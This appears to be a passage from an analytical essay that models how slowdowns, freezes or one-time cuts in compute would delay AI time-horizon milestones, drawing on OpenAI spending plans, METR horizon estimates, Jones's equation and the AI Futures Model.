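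For them to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year. Epoch AI expects this spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If spending were still $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled annually, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

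The companies that pay for most of this infrastructure are already reaching the limits of their own cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow or sell shares to keep spending, but then growth depends on what outside investors think of AI.

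*Slowdown After 2028* similarly predicts that developers can't fund the present growth in pretraining compute beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's increase would take until about 2050. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, which could be the beginning of such a success. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic and considers it feasible for present trends to continue until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown.

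Training compute faces a separate limit, because developers have increased it partly by making training runs longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs will last a year by around March 2029 (90% interval February 2028 to November 2030). If they then stop getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Experimental compute would not be affected, and with algorithmic efficiency growing at 1.265 log points a year, horizon growth would fall by only about 14%.

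### What OpenAI's newer plans imply

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. By July, the planned amount had reportedly risen to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A company presentation from that month gave a total of $856 billion, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Stan cautions that the $856 billion includes infrastructure, so the increase may partly reflect a different definition.

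Horizon growth can slow even with a larger total, because it depends on how fast compute grows. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If the $856 billion covers 2026 to 2030, that leaves $806 billion for the last four years, enough for spending to grow steadily by about 1.65-fold a year. If spending grows faster than that in 2027, it has to grow more slowly later.

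The table shows three ways to spend the money if chips become 30% more cost-effective each year. Here k is the growth rate of compute after 2027 as a fraction of the historical rate of 1.35 log points a year.

| Spending in 2027 | Growth in 2027 | Spending growth a year, 2028–2030 | Compute growth a year, 2028–2030 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $82 billion | 1.65× | 1.65× | 2.1× | 0.56 |
| $100 billion | 2× | 1.5× | 1.9× | 0.49 |
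| $150 billion | 3× | 1.2× | 1.6× | 0.33 |

These totals include the compute OpenAI uses to serve customers, but the proportionality claim is about R&D compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives separate training figures from an earlier plan, dated to the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI expected to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. If that total starts in 2026 and includes experiments, spending would double in 2027 and then grow about 1.3-fold a year. Because chips would also improve, R&D compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year after 2027, which gives a k of 0.39.

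OpenAI has raised its total since then, but the effect on k depends on when it spends the extra money. Raising every year's budget by the same percentage would leave all the growth rates, and k, unchanged.

The latest figures cover only 2026 and 2027. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). It also expects its revenue to rise from $35 billion to about $105 billion (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026).

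A company's revenue plus its cash burn roughly equals its total spending. For OpenAI, this total rises from $80 billion in 2026 to $145 billion in 2027, or about 1.8-fold. If compute spending grows at the same rate, OpenAI's compute will grow about 2.4-fold in 2027, after quadrupling in 2024 and again in 2025. On this estimate, the slowdown would begin before 2028.

OpenAI's forecast of its data-centre capacity suggests faster growth. The company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts would mean electrical power grew 2.5-fold a year. Compute would grow faster still, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The cash figures may be too low, because partners pay for much of the construction up front.

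Investors may not give OpenAI all the money it wants. *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI expects $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, slightly less than its planned spending on compute and infrastructure. According to Dina, by December 2026 the company was still trying to close a funding round it had scaled back to $20 billion. In contrast, Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed on the stock market in November.

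Whitfill and colleagues' projection uses only OpenAI's compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI's compute spending has been growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. A slowdown at OpenAI would have less effect on the longest horizons if Anthropic's spending kept growing and Anthropic took the lead.

OpenAI's long-range plans have also been poor forecasts. In early 2025 it expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. It raised that figure to $17 billion later in 2025, to $25 billion in early 2026 and finally to $45 billion. A company may plan only modest growth for distant years because it can't yet justify more to investors, then raise the plan as those years approach. The projected slowdown could therefore remain two or three years away in each new plan.

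Taken at face value, the newer plans still imply a slowdown around 2028 or somewhat earlier, with a k of about 0.3 to 0.6. A milder slowdown is plausible for the industry as a whole. If the leading developers' compute grew only as fast as global chip capacity has since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year, k would be 0.68. Global growth might be slowing too, but Epoch AI finds that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

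### The delay rule

Suppose the time horizon doubles every d months until compute growth falls to a fraction k of its old rate. If the proportionality claim is right, horizon growth falls to the same fraction, so each doubling now takes d/k months. With n doublings left, the milestone takes n × d/k months to reach instead of n × d. The difference is the delay:

delay = n × d × (1/k − 1)

where n = log₂(target horizon / horizon when compute growth slows).

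For example, suppose compute growth halves when the horizon is 21 hours, and the target is a working month of 167 hours. The horizon has to become about eight times as long, which takes three doublings. At seven months each, they would have taken 21 months. At half the rate, they take 42 months, so the delay is 21 months.

If compute growth halves, the delay equals the time that would have remained until the horizon reached the target. If compute growth falls to a third of its earlier rate, the delay is twice that time, and if it falls to three quarters, the delay is a third of that time. There is no delay if the horizon reaches the target before compute growth slows.

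A slowdown in compute growth delays longer tasks more because more doublings remain when it begins. Going from a working month to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 3.6 more doublings. If horizons double every seven months before compute growth halves, those doublings add 25 months to the delay.

Requiring higher reliability has the same effect. An AI system's 80% horizon is typically about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so it needs about 2.3 more doublings to reach any given length. That adds 16 months to the delay under the same assumptions. Whitfill and colleagues explain that the 50% horizon is already longer, so a larger share of the doublings it needs happen while growth is still fast.

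The product n × d is the time from the slowdown to the date when the old trend would have reached the milestone. If that time is two years and compute growth halves, the delay is two years. Stated in terms of this time, the rule holds even without a power law, as long as algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute.

The rule also applies to gradual slowdowns. A milestone arrives when compute reaches the level it would have had on the milestone's original date without the slowdown. A forecaster with a projected path for R&D compute can use it to find the delay.

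If algorithmic progress depends only partly on compute, the delay is shorter than the rule predicts. When compute growth halves but research staff keep growing, horizon growth may fall by about 44% instead of 50%, which makes the delay about a fifth shorter. If algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of compute, horizon growth falls by about 26%, and the delay is only about a third as long as predicted.

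### The published projections

Whitfill and colleagues start from the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth at OpenAI from 2018 to 2025. They convert the company's planned spending into computation by assuming chips keep improving at their past rate. Their projected compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. OpenAI's forecasts end in 2030, so the researchers apply the 2029–2030 growth rate to later years.

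Under these assumptions, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability is delayed from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% reliability is delayed by seven years. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by about two years.

The delay rule reproduces all three results fairly well if compute growth falls to a third of its old rate and the slowdown begins two years before the original date for a one-month horizon at 50%. Both values are inferred from the published delays. The table also shows the same milestones under a milder slowdown. It assumes seven-month doublings, a 40-hour working week, and an 80% horizon that is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

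| Milestone | Years from slowdown to original date | Published delay | Delay if k = 0.33 | Delay if k = 0.39 | Delay if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week at 50% | 0.8 | 2 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| One month at 50% | 2.0 | 4 years | 4.0 years | 3.1 years | 2.0 years |
| One month at 80% | 3.4 | 7 years | 6.7 years | 5.2 years | 3.4 years |

A k of one third is close to the low end of the range that OpenAI's newer plans imply. Raising k to 0.5, near the middle of that range, would halve the delays.

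The seven-year figure also depends heavily on what happens after OpenAI's forecasts end. On this reconstruction, the date when AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success moves from about 2031 to about 2038. A delay that long requires compute to keep growing slowly for most of the 2030s, which the plans neither support nor rule out. If compute growth recovered in 2032, perhaps because new chip factories opened, the delay would be much shorter.

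Whitfill and colleagues also projected what happens if the horizon responds less and less to additional compute, as their data on model families weakly suggest. A one-week horizon at 50% then comes seven years late instead of two. The flatter curve makes each doubling of the horizon require more effective compute, so the milestone would come later even without a slowdown. If k is one third, the slowdown triples the time remaining when it begins, so a seven-year delay means the milestone would otherwise have come three and a half years after that point. They therefore regard the delays from the power law as a minimum if the curve flattens and a maximum if it bends upwards.

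Slower compute growth may no longer be able to delay the one-week horizon. If the second-hand reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, AI systems reached it in September 2026, before compute growth slowed and about two years earlier than even the simple trend in the reconstruction predicted. This counts against the flattening curve as a forecast, though the curve was based on 2024 models trained with little reinforcement learning.

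### The same calculation from May 2026

In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability and 3.1 hours at 80%. A one-month horizon was then 3.4 doublings away at 50% and 5.8 at 80%.

Suppose compute growth halves in January 2028, almost 20 months later. The next table applies the rule with doubling times of seven months, as in the long-run trend, and four months, which is closer to the recent pace.

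| Doubling time | Reliability | Doublings left in January 2028 | Date without a slowdown | Date with a slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 50% | 0.6 | April 2028 | August 2028 | 4 months |
| 7 months | 80% | 2.9 | September 2029 | May 2031 | 20 months |
| 4 months | 50% | 0 | June 2027 | June 2027 | none |
| 4 months | 80% | 0.8 | April 2028 | July 2028 | 3 months |

All of these delays are far shorter than the published ones. At seven-month doublings, the 80% milestone slips by 20 months instead of seven years, and it would slip by 41 months if k were one third. The higher starting point therefore roughly halves the published delay, and the milder slowdown halves it again.

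The delay depends heavily on the doubling time, because a shorter doubling time leaves fewer doublings to complete when compute growth slows and makes each of them faster. If time horizons double every four months, AI systems reach a 50% time horizon of one month in mid-2027, before the assumed slowdown begins.

More distant milestones remain sensitive to compute even on the faster trend. Slower compute growth would delay an 80% time horizon of one working year by about 45 months on a trend of seven-month doublings and by 17 months on a trend of four-month doublings.

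Horizons may not keep doubling every four months until 2028 if that pace came from scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. If they double every four months until the end of 2026 and every seven months afterwards, about 2.1 doublings would remain to the 80% milestone when compute growth halves in January 2028. The milestone would then slip by about 15 months.

The delay also depends on when compute growth slows. At seven-month doublings, a slowdown in January 2027 would delay the 80% milestone by 32 months, while one in January 2029 would delay it by about eight. If compute growth halves, the delay shrinks by a year for each year later that the slowdown starts, and there is no delay if the milestone is reached before the slowdown.

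The calculation also overestimates the delay if algorithmic progress depends less on compute than Whitfill and colleagues assume. The 20-month delay falls to about 16 months if growing staff numbers drive part of that progress, and to about seven if algorithms improve regardless of compute. All these figures assume that horizon growth slows as soon as compute growth does, but models already in development would probably delay the effect.

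### How measurement errors change the dates

The 16-hour starting value is a lower bound. If the true horizon was 32 hours, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in September 2027, even if horizons doubled only every seven months, so a slowdown in 2028 would not delay it. The second-hand figure of 40 hours for Astra in September 2026 gives a similar date, November 2027. The four-month delay in the table is therefore smaller than the uncertainty from the starting value.

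If the starting horizon is off by a factor of two, reaching the milestone takes one more or one fewer doubling. If compute growth halves and horizons would otherwise double every seven months, this changes the delay by seven months, as long as the milestone still falls after the slowdown begins. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans about 3.7 doublings, so the delay differs by about 26 months between the two ends of the interval.

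The starting value for the 80% horizon is somewhat more reliable, because METR has many more tasks of around three hours than of 16 hours or more. But METR reads both horizons from the same fitted curve, so errors on long tasks can still affect the 80% value.

It is also unclear what AI systems with a 167-hour horizon could do, as that is more than four times as long as METR's longest tasks. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares a one-month task to a new employee's first project, which requires little knowledge of the company or its code. The post advises against extending the trend much further, partly because AI systems may by then be speeding up AI research.

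For many kinds of work, the milestone could be further away. Suppose AI horizons for some type of work are ten times shorter than on METR's tasks but grow at the same rate. Reaching a one-month horizon for that work would take 3.3 more doublings. If horizons had been doubling every seven months and compute growth halved in January 2028, reaching that horizon at 80% reliability would be delayed by about 44 months, compared with 20 months on METR's tasks.

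## What happens if compute is frozen or cut

In a compute slowdown, developers still get more compute every year, but the increases are smaller. In a freeze, R&D compute stays at its current level, for example because a treaty bans new AI chips. In a one-time cut, developers lose some of their existing compute, and growth may then resume at the old rate.

The proportionality equation works well only for the slowdown. For a freeze, it gives zero horizon growth from the first day. For a one-time cut, it gives an unchanged long-run growth rate but not the length of the delay. Jones's equation covers both cases because it describes how algorithmic progress moves from one growth rate to another.

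The table applies it to a developer whose compute had been growing by 1.35 log points a year, with λ = 1 and λ/β = 0.95. The columns show how far away a milestone was on the old trend, and the entries show the delay in years.

| Change in R&D compute | Milestone 1 year away | 2 years away | 5 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth halves, algorithms adjust at once | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Growth halves, algorithms adjust gradually | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
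| Compute falls tenfold, then grows at the old rate | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Compute stays frozen | 10 | about 190 | practically never |

Even a very large cut does less damage to distant milestones than a lasting slowdown, as long as growth resumes.

### How quickly algorithmic progress slows down

When compute growth halves, algorithmic progress does not immediately halve, because the developer still has as much compute for experiments as before and its algorithms are no harder to improve.

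How quickly progress slows follows from the earlier equation for changes in algorithmic growth:

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ × g_E − β × g_A

Let x be the gap between g_A and its steady-state value, (λ/β) × g_E. When the gap is small, the equation simplifies to

dx/dt ≈ −λ × g_E × x

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially, with a half-life of ln 2/(λ × g_E). If λ is 1 and compute grows by 1.35 log points a year, the half-life is about six months. The half-life doubles to just over 12 months if compute growth is halved, and triples to about 18 months if growth is cut to a third.

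Whitfill and colleagues write in a footnote that the half-life is "slightly longer" in a slowdown. This is accurate for a mild slowdown, since a 10% fall in compute growth lengthens the half-life by 11%, but it understates the effect in their own scenario, where compute growth falls to about a third of its old rate.

These half-lives are minimums if λ is at most 1, as Whitfill and Wu assume. If λ is 0.5, every half-life doubles, so the gap takes about two years to halve after compute growth halves. The formula holds only near the steady state, and the gap initially shrinks somewhat faster than these figures suggest. If λ is 1, half of the initial gap disappears in about seven months.

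In the long run, including the lag shortens the delay from halving compute growth by about six months, or by a year if λ is 0.5. A forecaster can ignore the lag when the expected delay is many years, but it matters more for near milestones. In the reconstruction of Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability was two years away when compute growth fell to a third of its previous rate. Including the lag reduces the resulting delay from four years to about 2.9.

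Developers also need time to install chips, turn research results into training runs and release the models. These steps would further delay the effect of a slowdown.

### A freeze

With constant experimental compute, Jones's equation makes A^β grow by the same amount every year. Starting from the steady state, it gives

A^β = A₀^β × (1 + λ × g_E × t)

Here A₀ is algorithmic efficiency when the freeze begins, g_E is the growth rate of experimental compute before the freeze, and t is the number of years since it began. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is its value before the freeze divided by 1 + λ × g_E × t, so it falls towards zero but never reaches it. If λ is 1, the rate falls from 1.28 log points a year to 0.55 after one year, 0.35 after two and 0.17 after five.

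Horizon growth falls by about half as soon as training runs stop getting larger, then keeps falling as algorithmic progress slows. At a γ of 0.454, the first doubling of the horizon after the freeze takes about three years, and the second takes another 15.

These times depend heavily on λ, even if λ/β stays the same. With a λ of 0.5, the first doubling takes under two years and the second about four more. The past ratio of algorithmic progress to compute growth determines only λ/β, so it isn't enough to tell which of these forecasts is right. This makes a freeze much harder to forecast than a slowdown, where λ affects only the lag.

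Growth in research staff would also keep algorithms improving. If labour has a weight of 0.33 in research and staff grows 2.4-fold a year, algorithmic growth settles at about 0.27 log points a year instead of zero, and horizons eventually double about every six years. If algorithms improve regardless of compute, horizons keep doubling about every 14 months throughout the freeze. A freeze would therefore distinguish between the competing explanations of algorithmic progress much faster than a slowdown would.

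The AI Futures Model, which includes human staff and AI labour, gives shorter delays than Jones's equation with compute alone. With the parameter values of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, AI systems can take over all of a developer's coding in 2030. If training and experimental compute stop growing at the start of 2027, that date moves to 2039, so the remaining progress takes about four times as long. Roughly, the freeze removes the half of progress that comes from larger training runs and slows the rest to about half speed on average over the following 12 years.

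If compute growth stops at the start of 2029 instead, the same milestone arrives in March 2031, about a year late. When compute growth stops that late, little progress toward the milestone remains, and algorithmic growth has hardly begun to fall.

### A one-time cut

Suppose a developer loses 90% of its R&D compute and the remainder then grows 3.5-fold a year. Compute returns to its old level after ln 10/ln 3.5 ≈ 1.8 years. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency depends only on the path of experimental compute, so it also ends up 1.8 years behind. Every distant milestone therefore arrives 1.8 years late, whatever the values of γ and λ/β. A hundredfold cut would double the delay to about 3.7 years.

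The first milestones slip a little less, because the developer keeps the algorithms it has already found. But its new training runs are ten times smaller, so its new models at first have only about a third of the old horizon. The old models hold the record until new ones overtake them, which takes about 17 months on the table's assumptions.

This calculation assumes that each model is trained from scratch, so models trained after a cut in compute use all the existing algorithms but don't build on any earlier training. In practice, a developer could keep training its best existing model.

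### Training as a flow

A cut followed by a freeze is a harder case, because growth never makes up for the lost compute. It also exposes a problem in models that measure training compute as a running total, as the AI Futures Model normally does. These models multiply all the training compute a developer has ever used by the developer's current algorithmic efficiency.

If a model ties capability to cumulative compute, a forecaster could represent a tenfold cut by dividing the total by ten. This would overstate the slowdown, because capability would fall at once, as though the developer had lost its best model. The forecaster could instead leave the total alone and add to it more slowly. But each new algorithm would raise the value of all past compute, as if the developer had repeated its old training runs with better methods without using any more compute, so the forecast would understate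 the slowdown.

Treating training as a flow avoids both errors. Let T be the training compute a developer uses per year, and Q the effective training compute it has accumulated. Then:

dQ/dt = A × T

Better algorithms increase the effective compute a developer gets from future training, but they don't add to what it has already accumulated. For example, a developer with 100 units of effective compute that adds 100 a year is growing at 100% a year. If its compute is cut tenfold, it adds only 10 units a year, and its growth rate drops to 10%. As its algorithms improve, the same chips add more each year, and growth recovers until effective compute (Q) grows at the same rate as algorithmic efficiency (A).

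Simulations with a version of the AI Futures Model modified in this way compare two developers whose compute is frozen, one at its full level and the other at a tenth of that level. The developer with less compute takes about six times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8) to get through the rest of takeoff, the period in which AI systems go from automating coding to superintelligence. If the rest of takeoff took two years without the cut, it would take about 12 with it. The difference would be larger if the comparison were with a developer whose compute kept growing.

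### Where the factor of six comes from

A short derivation approximately reproduces the result. Suppose that, at the same capability, the smaller developer's algorithms improve N times more slowly than the larger developer's. Once Q and A grow at the same rate, Q equals A × T/g_A. Both developers have the same Q, but the smaller one has a tenth of the training compute (T) and 1/N of the algorithmic growth rate (g_A), so its algorithms must be 10/N times as efficient as the larger developer's.

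More efficient algorithms are harder to improve, by a factor of (10/N)^β. The smaller developer also does less research. If the cut divides its research effort by r, then

N = r × (10/N)^β

and solving for N gives

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If β is very large, better algorithms can hardly make up for lost training compute, and N approaches 10. If β is close to zero, algorithms get no harder to improve as they get better, and N falls to r.

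Under the AI Futures Model's default settings, research rises with experimental compute to the power of 0.65 when experiments are the only bottleneck, which implies an r of about 4.5. With that r and a β of 0.6, N is 6.1. An r of 2.5 gives lower values of N and is closer to what AI researchers said about present conditions in interviews and surveys.

| Fall in research effort (r) | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
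|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 3.4 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 4.5× | 5.4 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 10× | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first two rows cover almost exactly the simulated interval. The last row corresponds to λ = 1 in Jones's equation, where a tenfold cut in compute makes both research and training ten times slower.

### Doubts about the estimate

The derivation assumes that r stays the same throughout development. That is more plausible late in takeoff, when AI labour is abundant and experiments limit research, than today. In simulations of a cut two years before AI can automate coding, the median slowdown falls to about fivefold.

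The simulations also treat progress as one continuous training run. Developers sometimes have to start from scratch to use a new architecture, which loses most of the benefit of their past training. With a tenth of the compute, retraining would take much longer, so the true slowdown could be larger than sixfold.

On the other hand, a developer with very capable AI researchers might learn more from each experiment or choose research that needs less compute. The surveys behind the model asked people about today's research, and their answers may not apply to AI systems that plan experiments much better than people do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about how fast software is currently improving.

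A slowdown factor is also little guide to the calendar delay unless one knows when the cut happens. In a related calculation, a 90% cut in the leading developer's compute, combined with an attack on the AI supply chain, would delay superintelligence by about seven and a half years if the cut came early, but by only six months if training was nearly complete.

### How much research a small budget allows

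Past research gives some evidence about the size of r. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips, or under a limit of the total computation used to train GPT-2. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

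That would suggest a fairly small r, but Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers. He left out failed attempts, earlier work and later tests at larger scale, and he could not include the private methods of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Among innovations that took significant computation, the amount required also grew about 2.5-fold each year. On that trend, a typical one would take 10^24 operations by 2028, so a limit that would have done little harm in the past could be a serious obstacle later.

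Counting innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major one. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains came from methods that need a lot of compute to show their benefits. In his team's tests on a small model, three methods that work at any scale reduced the compute needed by a combined factor of only about 3.5.

The Transformer shows how both findings can be true. Barnett estimates that its inventors used a single machine with about a hundredth of the computing power of eight H100s, yet most of the architecture's advantage appeared in much larger training runs.

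Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses experiments by Gundlach and colleagues to calculate how much algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold for training runs that grew as they did historically, but only 155-fold for runs fixed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency therefore doubled about every seven months for the growing runs and every 13 months for the fixed ones. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so progress at a fixed scale has been much slower since its introduction.

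Jones's equation leaves this effect out, so a freeze on the size of training runs could slow algorithmic progress more than the equation implies. But Forethought notes that the opposite is also possible. Each new scale of compute may make different methods useful, so a freeze at a much higher level than today's might leave researchers with many unexplored improvements.

DeepSeek-V3 is a partial real-world test of how restricted compute affects progress. Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, and its final training run took only 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson attributes its strong performance to better algorithms, and observes that the most important of them work best at scale. DeepSeek could also learn from developers with more compute, which developers could do less if everyone faced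 the same cut.

Better algorithms gradually make any fixed limit on compute less effective. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3- to 60-fold a year. Algorithms would make up for a tenfold cut in about two years at the slowest of those rates and seven months at the fastest. But developers achieved those rates while their compute was growing. In Jones's equation, a tenfold gain in efficiency after a freeze takes almost eight years if λ is 1 and three and a half years if λ is 0.5.

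### Pausing research while compute keeps growing

An agreement could also stop AI development without stopping the construction of data centres. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival countries in which compute keeps doubling every six months, assuming that four times the research compute only doubles the pace of research. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. It would need 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two, although neither country's AI has improved. These numbers describe a hypothetical scenario and are not estimates of real countries' abilities.

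In Jones's equation, too, most of the effect of a research pause is temporary if compute keeps growing. Suppose research stops for two years while compute grows by 1.35 log points a year. When research resumes, the developer has about 15 times as much experimental compute and the same algorithms as before. If λ is 1, algorithms at first improve 15 times as fast as before the pause. One year after research resumes, the horizon is only about 11% shorter than it would have been without the pause, or about a third shorter if λ is 0.5. Training and testing new models would take longer than the equation implies, but most of the two-year delay would still disappear unless the agreement also limited the growth of compute.
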